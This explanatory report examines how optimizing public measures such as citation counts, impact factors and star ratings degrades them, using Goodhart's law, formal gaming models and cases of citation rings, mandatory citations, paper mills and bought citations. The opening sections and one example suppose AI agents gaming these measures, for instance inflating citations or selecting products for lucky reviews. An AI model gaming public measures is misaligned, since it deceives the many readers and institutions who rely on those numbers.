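# How AI agents that optimize public measures could degrade them

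## What public measures are and why they are shared resources

A citation count is the number of later works that list a paper among their references. Scientists cite one another for many reasons, but useful papers tend to get more citations, so someone outside the field can look up the count and get a rough idea of how much a paper mattered. Star ratings, university rankings and the scores of AI models on standard tests also let people judge things they lack the time or training to judge for themselves.

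A *public measure* is a published number or rank that outsiders use to judge quality. It should track the *underlying quality*, which nobody can observe directly. A measure is *informative* to the extent that it separates higher from lower underlying quality, and the correlation between the measure and that quality can express how informative it is.

A biologist who wants one of her papers to collect more citations can release its data in a form that other laboratories can reuse. This is *improvement*, because it raises both the measure (the citation count) and the underlying quality (the paper's usefulness). She can also cite the paper in everything she writes, relevant or not. This is *gaming*, because it raises the count without improving the paper. Gaming that also breaks the rules or deceives people, such as paying strangers to cite the paper, is *manipulation*. A lecture tour to publicize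 the paper counts as gaming under this definition because it leaves the paper unchanged, but it may bring an overlooked paper closer to the count it deserves.

The *steward* of a public measure is the body that compiles and polices it, such as a citation index, a review platform, or the maintainers of an AI benchmark. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. An agent instructed to raise a citation count could take any of the biologist's routes, and the instruction gives it no reason to prefer the honest one.

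### Two measures of research

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, as a one-number summary of a scientist's work. A scientist has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the remaining papers have no more than h each. When the papers are ranked from most to least cited, h is the last rank at which a paper has at least as many citations as its rank.

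A researcher whose six papers have been cited 25, 12, 6, 5, 4 and 1 times has an h-index of 4, because the fourth paper has at least four citations but the fifth has fewer than five. One more citation to the fifth paper would raise h to 5, while twenty more to the top paper would leave it unchanged. Reaching 6 would then take seven more citations, one each to the fourth and fifth papers and five to the sixth. Hirsch noted that scientists who wanted to raise their h by citing themselves would target the papers just below the threshold. He still thought self-citation distorted h much less than it distorted the total citation count, since most self-citations go to papers where they don't change h.

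Hirsch had hiring, promotion and grants in mind when he proposed the h-index. For physicists at major research universities he suggested, with large error bars, an h of about 10 to 12 for tenure and about 18 for a full professorship, and he warned that a single number should not decide such important matters alone. Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025) observe in *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* that citation-based indicators are now often used in hiring, promotion and funding. Empirical studies gave reason to adopt them. According to *The Rise and Rise of Citation Analysis*, a 2007 overview, several had found that the h-index correlates positively with peer evaluation of research quality.

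The journal impact factor applies to journals. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) sets out the formula that Clarivate, the company behind the Web of Science citation database, uses each year. For 2025 it is

impact factor = (citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024) ÷ (articles and reviews the journal published in 2023 and 2024).

A journal with 10 articles and reviews from those two years and 8 citations to them in 2025 has an impact factor of 0.8. Two more citations would raise it to 1.0. For a journal with 1,015 articles and reviews and 4,806 citations, four more citations would leave the published figure at 4.7, so a small journal's impact factor is far easier to change than a large one's. Citations to editorials and letters also count in the numerator, although the editorials and letters themselves are left out of the denominator,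 so a much-cited editorial raises the impact factor without adding to the article count.

Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher created the impact factor to help choose journals for an early citation index. Librarians now use Clarivate's figures to manage their collections, publishers to assess competitors, and researchers to decide where to submit. Clarivate points out that the impact factor does not reflect the citation performance of single articles. It therefore lacks the information a hiring committee would need to grade a candidate's paper.

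### Why gaming costs everyone who reads the number

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people govern fisheries, forests, irrigation systems and other shared resources. She and the librarian Charlotte Hess later extended this work to information. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) sorts goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others.

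| | Use leaves as much for others | Use leaves less for others |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Public goods (a sunset, common knowledge) | Common-pool resources (an irrigation system, a library) |
| Easy to keep people out | Toll or club goods (a country club, a day-care center) | Private goods (a doughnut, a personal computer) |

A citation count resembles a public good in one way: a million people can read it without leaving any less for the next reader. Hess and Ostrom (2007) likewise say in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* that use does not deplete most knowledge, and that the more people share it, the better.

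Gaming is a different sort of use. An author who inflates a count keeps the whole benefit, while later readers can still read the number as easily, but it separates good work from bad a little less well. Pollution works the same way, and Hess and Ostrom list it among the threats to knowledge commons. The measure's informativeness therefore behaves like a common-pool resource, because anyone who can get a work into the count can reduce it, and it is hard to keep such people out. Hess and Ostrom define a commons as a resource that a group shares and that is subject to social dilemmas, situations in which what benefits each member leaves the group worse off. In that sense, the *measurement commons* is the stock of public measures that many people rely on and that anyone's gaming can make less informative for all.

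Rankings add a second kind of harm, because one journal's rise can push another down. Clarivate illustrates its ranking rules with an imaginary category of ten journals, in which the fifth has an impact factor of 1.3 and sits in the second quartile, and the sixth has 1.1 and sits in the third. If the sixth journal published 100 articles and reviews, 30 extra citations would raise its impact factor to 1.4. It would take fifth place, and the old fifth would drop a quartile without having changed. The old fifth loses its place whether the citations came from better papers or were arranged by an editor. Readers get a more accurate ranking in the first case and are misled in the second, but they can't tell from the ranking which one happened.

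The biologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known argument about commons in 1968. Hardin reasoned that herders who share a pasture will each add cattle until together they ruin it, and that only private ownership or government control can stop them. Hess and Ostrom reply that Hardin had described land open to anyone, used by people who hardly communicate and consider only their immediate interest. Field studies repeatedly found groups that managed shared resources well. In 1990 Ostrom used such studies to list traits that lasting institutions tend to have, including clear boundaries, monitoring of members' behavior and sanctions that start small and grow. But the evidence came from small, homogeneous systems, and Hess and Ostrom leave open whether the list applies to something as large as knowledge. This doubt is especially serious for citation counts, because most of the people who contribute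 to them are strangers to one another.

In *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, Pollock accepts the analogy with natural resources but insists that the differences are fundamental. One encouraging difference for measures is that a steward can delete false citations and recalculate the number, whereas nobody can put back a caught fish. This only corrects gaming that somebody has found. Clarivate, for instance, began excluding citations to and from retracted papers from the impact factor in 2025.

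### Where the label fits

A company owns the impact factor, but that does not rule out calling it a commons. Hess and Ostrom distinguish the type of resource from who owns it, and they include corporations among the possible owners of common-pool resources. Gaming the impact factor harms authors, librarians and rival journals who own no part of it.

In most other respects, the impact factor is better described as "privately owned infrastructure." Clarivate's editors maintain a database of more than 2 billion cited references, in part by matching misspelled and abbreviated journal titles. Clarivate also sets the formula, decides when to withhold a journal's figure, forbids subscribers to post the data on the web, and requires permission to use the data in published research on citations. For readers, the full database is a toll good. However, restricting access does little to keep the data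 informative. It cannot stop an editor from pressing authors for citations, or a website from advertising an impact factor that its journal does not have, a practice Clarivate warns about.

Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic literature, has almost no safeguards against manipulation of its metrics. It computes researchers' h-indexes and i10-indexes, the latter being the number of a researcher's papers with at least ten citations. Al-Sinani and Mitchell found clusters of thin, near-identical papers on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share their work, and judged them to be largely AI-generated. Google Scholar had processed such papers automatically, and their citations had changed its metrics for the people they cited. Al-Sinani and Mitchell then had ChatGPT write a fake paper, added citations to at least three of the suspect papers, and uploaded it to ResearchGate under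 invented names. The site accepted it, and within 24 hours the suspect papers' citation counts had risen. The test followed one paper for a short time, and the researchers concede that they could not control for other causes of the rise. It is decent evidence that such an upload can get through, but it doesn't measure how often people try.

Google Scholar is close to a public good for its readers, but for those who add to its citation counts it is more like Hardin's pasture. Hess and Ostrom warn against confusing open access to land, which can exhaust the land, with open access to information, which usually benefits everyone. A citation index has both kinds of open access. Anyone can read it without harming it, but nearly anyone can also contribute to it, and those contributions can damage it.

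Some writers would not call either case a commons. An essay in The Wealth of the Commons, a collection on shared resources, argues that knowledge is a common-pool resource but not necessarily a commons, because private rights holders or the state may manage it. Under that stricter definition, which depends on who governs the resource, neither Clarivate's measure nor Google's qualifies. This report uses "measurement commons" to describe who bears the loss when a measure degrades, without implying that users govern it.

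A private test is not a shared resource. Suppose a manufacturer writes its own examination for suppliers and shows neither the questions nor the results to anyone else. A supplier may still find a way to cheat, but the manufacturer bears the loss and has both the motive and the power to write a better examination. If the manufacturer starts to publish the results, outsiders will begin to rely on them, and the test becomes a public measure even if the questions stay secret. Secrecy then makes gaming harder, but outsiders still share the harm when it happens.

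### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Long before anyone applied the idea of a commons to measures, people who worked with official statistics had noticed that measures become less reliable when they are used for control. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each country chose the definition of money that had had the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, he proposed Goodhart's law, which says that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

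Goodhart meant the line as a joke and says it rested on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a stronger claim than Goodhart's, which says "tend to". How much information a measure loses depends on how people try to influence it. Goodhart's entry adds that authorities that have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation when they see it. A measure's steward may be tempted to do the same.

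The psychologist Donald Campbell had been proposing versions of a related law, now called Campbell's law, since 1969. *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979) states that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law does not include this distortion of the activity. One of Campbell's examples is a school program in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to the test questions, so the scores stopped reflecting what the children knew, and the children got worse lessons. Another example is police departments under pressure to solve more crimes. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably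 not committed.

Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Perhaps the most telling example came from Chicago, where vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. People still trusted the census more than the voting figures, which they distrusted. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made no use of the census until recently.

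## How optimization makes a measure less informative

Goodhart and Campbell described the tendency with examples, but neither worked out in detail how a measure loses information. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which this happens. In its model, a regulator cannot directly observe the goal it wants to reach, so it selects whatever scores above a threshold on a metric. A prize committee that shortlists the most-cited papers is a regulator in this sense, and so is a shopper who looks only at products with more than four stars. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization collapses the statistical relationship between the goal and the metric.

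### Four mechanisms

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a paper's citation count reflects its quality plus luck, such as appearing just before a large conference. The papers at the top of the prize committee's list will tend to be both good and lucky. If luck varies as much as quality does, a paper that scores 4 points above average will typically be only 2 points above average in quality. This happens with any inexact measure, even when nobody games it. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) adds that the correlation weakens among high scorers. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but among the tallest people the best few players are probably not the very tallest. Citation counts should likewise be better at separating good papers from poor ones than at choosing among ten famous ones.

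*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the metric into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, a shopper may have learned that kettles with 500 reviews are usually better than kettles with 20, but a kettle with 50,000 reviews may have so many because of a giveaway, a case the shopper has never encountered. The relationship can also fail because it was only an approximation, as when a curve looks straight over a short stretch.

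In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A dean might notice that the department's best papers have many co-authors abroad and require everyone to recruit some. Citations would go up because co-authors cite their own work, but the papers would be no better, and the count would now partly measure obedience to the dean. The dean misunderstood what caused what, but an intervention can have this effect even without a misunderstanding. For example, someone who understands wind perfectly will still change the wind in a valley by building many windmills there.

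*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Sometimes the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A university that pays a bonus per citation may find its staff citing one another. The problem can also arise without a reward. Suppose a drug company commissions many studies and publishes only those that both favor its drug and look likely to attract citations. Doctors who then read the most-cited papers will see a selection biased toward the company's drug, even though every citation is genuine.

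These mechanisms often occur together. For example, a seller's AI agent could launch a hundred near-identical products and keep the one whose early reviews happened to be good. This is adversarial because the agent has its own goal, but it works by selecting for luck, and no review has to be fake. Manheim and Garrabrant thought that the importance of all these effects depends on how much people optimize for the metric, and that AI therefore makes them more pressing.

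### Muddled information

The model in *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) helps us judge how much information a measure will lose, which the list of mechanisms does not tell us. In the model, people differ in their *natural action*, what they would do if they had no reason to impress anyone, and their *gaming ability*, how easily they can go beyond it. An observer sees only the final action. As the stakes rise, that action reveals more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural action.

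In their 2020 slides on a related model, Frankel and Kartik count skill, how much a person stands to gain, and how willing they are to cheat as parts of gaming ability.

Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) contains a linear version that shows why stakes matter. Suppose each extra point of score is worth v to an author, and raising the score by b points takes effort worth b²/(2eG), where G is the author's gaming ability and e is how easy the measure is to manipulate. The author raises the score until the effort for one more point is worth as much as the point itself, which happens at b = evG. Because v multiplies G, higher stakes (a larger v) raise everyone's score and also widen the gaps between good and bad gamers.

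Let m stand for ev, the overall intensity of gaming, and let Q be underlying quality. The score is then

S = Q + mG.

Suppose that Q has a variance of 1, that G has a standard deviation of s, and that the two are independent. The covariance of S with Q is 1, and the variance of S is 1 + m²s². The correlation between score and quality is therefore

1/√(1 + m²s²).

The last column of the table shows how often the better of two randomly chosen papers has the higher score, assuming that quality and gaming ability both follow bell curves. Guessing at random would identify the better paper 50% of the time.

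| Gaming intensity (m) | Spread of gaming ability (s) | Correlation of score with quality | Better paper scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 79% |

In the first three rows, people game more and the measure gets worse. In the last row, cheap tools double the intensity of gaming from 1 to 2 but also bring people's abilities closer together, so the spread s falls from 1 to 0.4. The correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.78. The ranking is more accurate even though there is twice as much gaming per unit of ability, because the correlation depends only on the product ms, which falls from 1 to 0.8. Tools that double the intensity leave the correlation unchanged if they halve the spread, and improve it if they shrink the spread further.

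The scores do inflate. If average gaming ability is 2, the average score is 2 points too high at m = 1 and 4 points too high at m = 2. A reader who knows the average inflation can subtract it. Ball (2019) makes the same point in *Scoring Strategic Agents* about scores built from several features, such as credit scores, showing that if everyone is equally able to distort a feature, everyone distorts it by the same amount and the reader can recover the original. But a hiring committee that kept using a fixed threshold, such as Hirsch's h of 10 to 12 for tenure, would promote too many people.

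So gaming that takes little effort can inflate scores without changing the ranking. Finding out whether AI agents actually make gaming ability more equal requires evidence from outside the model.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The model assumes that good gamers are no better or worse than anyone else at the thing being measured. If quality and gaming ability have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

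(1 + ρms)/√(1 + 2ρms + m²s²).

When m and s are both 1, a ρ of 0.5 raises the correlation between score and quality from 0.71 to 0.87, while a ρ of −0.5 lowers it to 0.50. If ρ stays at −0.5 and m rises to 2, the correlation falls to zero. With still more gaming, it turns negative, and high scores become a sign of low quality. Frankel and Kartik find a negative ρ plausible for fake reviews, since sellers who buy them may also skimp on product quality. For admission tests they expect a positive ρ, since richer students tend to have both better schooling and better test preparation. For citations, ρ could be positive or negative. A large, well-funded laboratory may be good at both research and self-promotion, but authors with weak papers have more reason to buy citations.

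The model also has no maximum score. Suppose three products deserve ratings of 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6, and each seller adds 1.2 stars through gaming. Without a maximum, the products would stay in the same order. On a five-star scale, all three end up at 5.0, and shoppers can't use the ratings to tell them apart. Citation counts have no maximum, so equal gaming is less harmful to them than to star ratings.

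Equal ability to raise a score preserves the ranking only if nearly everyone uses that ability. Suppose a tool adds 2 points to the score of whoever uses it, and use is unrelated to quality. If all authors use it, the scores rank papers perfectly by quality. If half do, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71, and at 10% or 90% it is 0.86. A tool that everyone would eventually use therefore does the most damage when half of authors have adopted it. Some people may never adopt it. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) models agents who face the same rewards and the same basic costs and differ only in their aversion to gaming. If a tenth of authors refuse to use the tool on principle, the correlation is still a fairly high 0.86, but an average paper by one of them ranks below about 98% of the papers by everyone else.

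The intensity of gaming also depends on how much readers trust the score. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that making a metric somewhat harder to game can increase gaming. This happens where scores set prices, such as wages or loan terms, and most of the metric's variation is gameable. Readers' trust then grows faster than the opportunities for gaming shrink, so each point becomes more valuable. It doesn't happen where ranks allocate a fixed number of places. By similar reasoning, tools that equalized gaming ability could make readers trust a score more, which would increase gaming again and undo some of the benefit.

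The formula also leaves out luck, so it gives a perfect correlation when there is no gaming, which real measures never reach. Adding luck that varies as much as quality would lower the correlation to 0.71 with no gaming, and to 0.58 when m and s are both 1. It would lower the correlation in every row of the table but leave the rows in the same order.

### When optimization is improvement

The most contestable assumption is that everything people do to raise a score is gaming. Researchers in *strategic classification*, a branch of machine learning that studies how people respond to published decision rules, began with the same assumption. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues formalized the problem as a game in which a decision maker commits to a rule and people then change their features at some cost. The classical version assumes these changes don't affect a person's true category, as *Linear Strategic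 Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) explains. For example, an applicant who closes a credit card to get a loan is no more likely to repay it. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the first model in which people can also genuinely improve.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) reports a condition from this literature that a decision rule can induce improvement only if some way of improving brings more reward for the effort than every way of gaming. Suppose a biologist could spend 100 hours preparing her data for release and gain 50 citations, or spend one hour adding references to her own work and gain 5. An hour of gaming brings ten times as many citations as an hour of improvement, so a reward for citations would push her toward gaming. If an AI agent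 cut the data work to 5 hours, improvement would bring 10 citations an hour, against 5 for gaming, and the reward would favor improvement. The effect of new tools therefore depends on which of the two they make easier. When gaming is easy and everyone does it equally, as in the table's last row, the ranks may stay accurate while people have less reason to do better work.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) gives a reason to expect gaming from people who are already doing fairly well. In its model, manipulation takes less effort than improvement but may fail, while improvement always works. People above a certain starting level prefer manipulation. The paper compares this result with reports that students who cheat tend to have higher grades. Where that pattern holds, gaming and quality would be positively correlated, which is the less harmful case.

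The best evidence that higher stakes can make a measure more informative comes from Brazil's national high-school exam, the ENEM, which began as a way to assess schools. Between 2009 and 2017, federal universities in different states adopted it for admissions at different times, so similar students took the same exam with little at stake in some places and a great deal in others. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared how results changed as the stakes rose. The correlation between scores and whether students stayed in college and graduated rose by roughly 10 to 30%. This happened even though the results also showed what looks like gaming. The gap in average scores between private and public school students widened by roughly 10%, and it widened most for private schools that specialized in test preparation.

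The increase also appeared among students in the same college programs, so it didn't arise merely because high scorers got into better ones. Private school students had improved across a wide range of skills, and the skills in which they improved most also tended to be better predictors of success in college. Much of the test preparation seems to have taught them something, or at least to have revealed who could learn and work hard. (The results on earnings were inconclusive, because the data came too early in the students' careers.)

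This is a serious objection to treating all optimization as harmful. It does not contradict Frankel and Kartik, whose result concerns natural actions. The universities wanted to know who would succeed in college, which depends partly on the ability to prepare for a hard exam. I don't expect the finding to carry over to bought citations or fake reviews. A student has to sit the exam in person, so most ways of raising the score depend on the student's own knowledge, whereas an author can raise a citation count without learning anything or changing the paper.

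Optimization can also improve what a measure covers at the expense of what it leaves out. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, imagines a department that maximizes its number of publications. Research success may rise at first, but staff have limited time, and eventually they flood journals with variations of the same paper. Neth also gives a numerical example in which the true value is the sum of two good things, x and y, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. Measuring and maximizing only x brings x to about 4.25 and y to zero. The total value for a department that started with 3 of each falls from 6 to about 4.25, while the total for one that started with 2 of each rises slightly, from 4. A crude measure can therefore help a department that was wasting its resources and hurt one that was using them well. The gain in x is real in both cases, so a steward who looked only for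 cheating would miss the damage.

### The commons argument, premise by premise

If a measure's informativeness is a common-pool resource, there is a simple argument that people will use too much of it:

1. People who game a public measure keep the gain.
2. The loss of information falls on everyone who reads the measure.
3. People who game ignore the losses of others.
4. Therefore, there will be more gaming than readers would accept if they could decide together.

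Suppose an author pays $50 for a boost that is worth $500 to her, and 10,000 readers each lose 10 cents because they make slightly worse decisions. She gains $450 and the readers lose $1,000 in total, but no single reader loses enough to complain.

The gain from gaming a measure is private, but it may not last. If rivals game it by the same amount, everyone returns to their old rank, the effort is wasted, and nobody can stop without falling behind. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) finds that in winner-take-all contests with N candidates, the candidates' efforts to signal their quality use up (N − 1)/N of the surplus, or 90% with ten candidates. This waste is separate from the loss of information, and it can be large even when the ranking stays accurate. Since the fraction depends only on the number of candidates, they may game more when gaming takes less effort.

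The claim that readers lose information is the weakest part of the argument. It fails when everyone games equally on a scale without a ceiling, and it failed in Brazil, where the response to higher stakes made scores more useful. It also fails when publicity brings an overlooked paper closer to the citation count it deserves. When information is lost, the harm can fall unevenly. Specialists who read the papers lose little, but a journal that drops a quartile because of a rival's gaming loses a lot and has good reason to complain. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies organizations that train an AI model together without pooling their data, and defines the "price of gaming" as the welfare lost when a given fraction of them game the metrics. Estimating the same quantity for citations would be much harder, because the losses consist of many small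 mistakes by readers whom nobody observes.

The premise that people who game a measure ignore these losses seems safe, with two exceptions. Those people are often readers too, but an author who is one of 10,000 readers bears only a ten-thousandth of the harm. A publisher with hundreds of journals has more to lose if people stop believing in impact factors, and might restrain itself a little. Punishment can make others take the harm into account, to the extent that stewards catch them.

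People who rely on a measure are harmed when it becomes less informative, but they also contribute to the problem. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik show that letting more observers see people's actions can worsen the information that existing observers get. If a university begins to use citation counts for promotions, authors have a new reason to game them, and the counts become less informative for librarians who already relied on them.

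Readers can respond by trusting the score less, which also makes gaming less worthwhile. In the linear model, with m and s at 1 and full trust set at a weight of 1, Frankel and Kartik calculate that readers who keep adjusting to what they observe will settle on a weight of about 0.68. This raises the correlation between score and quality to 0.83, from 0.71 under full trust. A weight of 0.59 would serve readers better, with a correlation of 0.86, but each reader, taking authors' behavior as given, would then gain by trusting the score more. Similarly, a single bank that deliberately underused credit scores would only put itself at a disadvantage to its competitors. Competing readers therefore rely on the measure more than they would if they could all agree to hold back. In this example, agreement would reduce their average squared error only from about 0.32 to 0.29, though Frankel and Kartik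 show that the gain is very large for some other values.

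## How citation counts are manipulated, with and without language models

Frankel and Kartik model gaming ability as a single quantity. For citations, that ability can come from friends who return favors, an editor's power over authors, money, or a language model and a free account on a website that hosts papers. These differ in how much money and effort they require and in how many citation indexes count the resulting citations.

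Web of Science and Scopus mainly cover publications that have passed an editorial selection. Google Scholar does not select publications this way, so a citation from a fake paper on a personal web page can raise Google Scholar's counts without affecting those in the other two indexes.

| Method | Who gains | What it costs | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive self-citation | The author, or a journal that cites itself | Almost nothing | All three indexes |
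| Reciprocal citation | Every member of the group | Favors owed to the other members | All three, if the members publish in selected journals |
| Required citation | The journal, editor or reviewer who demands it | Little, unless someone reports it | All three |
| Bought citations | The buyer and the seller | About $3 each in a 2025 advertisement | Google Scholar, and sometimes the selective indexes |
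| Fake papers uploaded to be counted | Whoever the fakes cite | The time to generate and upload a document | Mainly Google Scholar |

### Self-citation and citation rings

Most scientists build on their own earlier work, so they have good reasons to cite themselves, but rewards seem to encourage them to do it more. *On the Vulnerability of Citation Metrics* (Smarsly, 2026) reviews research showing that civil engineering professors in Italy cited themselves notably more often after the country introduced citation-based accreditation. It also cites a study in which about 92% of promotion policies referred to citation-based indicators, so the temptation isn't limited to Italy. Journal editors can also raise their journals' citation counts by publishing editorials or review articles that cite the journals' recent papers.

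Self-citation is also the easiest method to detect, because the citing and cited papers share an author's name. An index can leave such citations out.

Members of a citation ring raise their citation counts by citing each other instead of themselves. If ten authors each publish five papers a year and cite each of the other nine once in every paper, each author gains 45 citations a year. An outsider would have to look at the whole group to notice the pattern, and the same pattern could come from ten people who work on the same narrow subject and have good reason to read each other.

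Some rings allegedly also pressure outsiders to cite them. *Uncovering a “citation ring”* (Fisch, 2026) describes how the economist María de los Ángeles Oviedo García examined what publishers disclose about the editors of their papers. She concluded that a group of co-authors who served as editors and reviewers had passed review assignments among themselves, then insisted that the authors under review cite the group's work. The researcher at the center of the allegation categorically denies any coordination or pressure. An author awaiting a decision is in a poor position to refuse such a request, because one irrelevant reference does far less harm to the author than a rejection. Elsevier's advice to reviewers, *Top tips on identifying citation misconduct*, lists an excess of reviewer-suggested citations to a single group of authors or journals as a warning sign.

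### The surgery journals

A journal can also make citation a condition of publication. The *International Journal of Surgery* required authors to cite reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a particular kind of study should report. In 2022 the journal had an impact factor of 15.3, the second highest among surgery journals. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers scientific misconduct, later published an investigation which found that the policy had inflated the impact factor and so made the journal more attractive to authors and readers.

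A journal's impact factor rises when papers are required to cite a guideline it published. Suppose a journal published 500 articles and reviews in the two years that count toward its impact factor, one of them a guideline. If 1,000 papers must cite that guideline this year, the requirement alone adds 2.0 to the impact factor, even if no author found the guideline useful. The citations can come from the publisher's other journals, so that they don't look like self-citations. A guideline drops out of the calculation after two years, but a new edition would count for another two.

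Requiring authors to follow a checklist may well improve surgical papers, but the rule that they must also cite it raises the journal's citation measure without making its papers better. The citation rule needed no secret deal or false statement by any author, so a search for fraud could easily have missed it.

A week after the investigation appeared, Clarivate put the journal and five others from the same publishing group on hold. During a hold, the Web of Science stops indexing a journal's new papers while Clarivate re-evaluates it. Clarivate has delisted about 85% of the journals it has put on hold and re-evaluated, and a delisted journal loses its impact factor.

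The timing suggests that the investigation prompted the hold, but Clarivate declined to give specific reasons and cited only concerns about content quality. Other problems could also explain the hold. An Indian paper mill had claimed connections on the group's editorial boards, and an anesthesiologist and journal editor had pointed out what he called "blatant absurdities" in more than a dozen of the group's case reports. The hold is therefore weak evidence that Clarivate objects to mandatory citation itself.

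The Dutch publisher Wolters Kluwer, which had bought the group in 2022, dropped some of the citation and study-registration requirements after the investigation. A bibliometrics expert told Retraction Watch that the effects would not "reverse quickly or easily". One reason to agree is that papers written under the old rule keep their references and go on appearing for a while. Another is that a high impact factor attracts stronger submissions, which earn genuine citations, so part of an inflated figure can later become deserved.

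### Paper mills in cancer research

Paper mills sell fabricated papers, authorships or citations, and they can use each new paper to cite their earlier ones. People who investigate research fraud had suspected for years that mills do this. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and his colleagues tested the suspicion on 33,159 papers published from 2012 to 2023 in 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals. They posted the study online as a preprint in May 2026, before peer review, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in October.

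The team identified suspected mill papers using a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, that they had trained on titles and abstracts. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* describes the tool, which flags a paper when its title and abstract resemble those of papers that journals have retracted as mill products. The tool also flagged many papers in which other researchers had found incorrect gene sequences or cell lines, although it was not given those findings. This is good evidence that it detects more than writing style.

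The tool flagged 4,085 of the 33,159 papers (12.3%), in 19 of the 20 journals. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that the flagged papers received 50 to 100% more citations than the others one to three years after publication. Yet they had fewer readers, and people opened them online less often. They also tended to cite one another.

The Chinese journalist 许 (2026), in *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*, adds that the citation gap was widest in the first years after publication, which are the years that count toward an impact factor, and then narrowed. The team built a similar two-year citation rate and estimated that the flagged papers may have made it 10 to 21% higher each year than it would otherwise have been for the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*. The journal's publisher, BMC, is reviewing the findings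 and would not comment in the meantime on whether the papers had inflated its journals' figures.

Adam Day, the founder of the research-data company Clear Skies, objects that earlier work found the tool had flagged genuine papers by mistake. Barnett replies that some of the 4,085 may well be genuine but that, in such a large sample, they would not change the overall pattern. The reply is sound if the mistakes are random, because genuine papers among the flagged ones would make the two groups look more alike. It is weaker if the tool tends to flag papers from a crowded field with formulaic titles, where researchers would cite one another heavily without any scheme.

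But papers in a crowded field should also have more readers, and the flagged papers had fewer. This finding is the hardest to explain without manipulation, although the people who cite these papers could be reading them on sites the study did not count. The university's own announcement, *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* (QUT, 2026), uses the phrase "likely manipulation", which seems about right.

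The study helps answer whether people who are good at gaming citations tend to do better or worse research, which the model left open. If most of the flagged papers came from paper mills, then gaming and quality are negatively correlated in this field, the case in which a measure loses information fastest. If each flagged paper gets 50 to 100% more citations than other papers, the flagged 12.3% would collect about 17 to 22% of all citations. A reader who used early citations to find good work would be more likely to pick a suspect paper than one who chose at random.

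Very little of this required a chatbot, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, near the end of the period, and the pattern depends on a business that controls many papers and can decide what they cite. Barnett describes customers as buying the citations along with the paper.

### Citations for sale

Customers can also buy citations separately. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) searched more than 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles for irregular citation patterns. One suspicious profile led the researchers to a company that had supplied its owner with citations. They invented a scientist, had a language model write 20 articles under that name, created a Google Scholar profile, and paid the company to boost it. The profile gained 50 citations. The purchase shows that citations can be bought and that Google Scholar counts them, but not how many of the 1.6 million profile owners have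 bought them. Later work by the same group found that fake preprints were a key way of producing the citations, according to The Publication Plan's *Citation manipulation* (2024).

Citations can be bought cheaply. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, reports an advertisement from a WhatsApp group that offered 100 Google Scholar citations for $300. The researcher from the first section, who has six papers and an h-index of 4, could reach an h-index of 6 with eight well-placed citations, which would cost $24 at that rate. The advertisement linked to the profile of an apparent customer whose yearly citations rose from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024.

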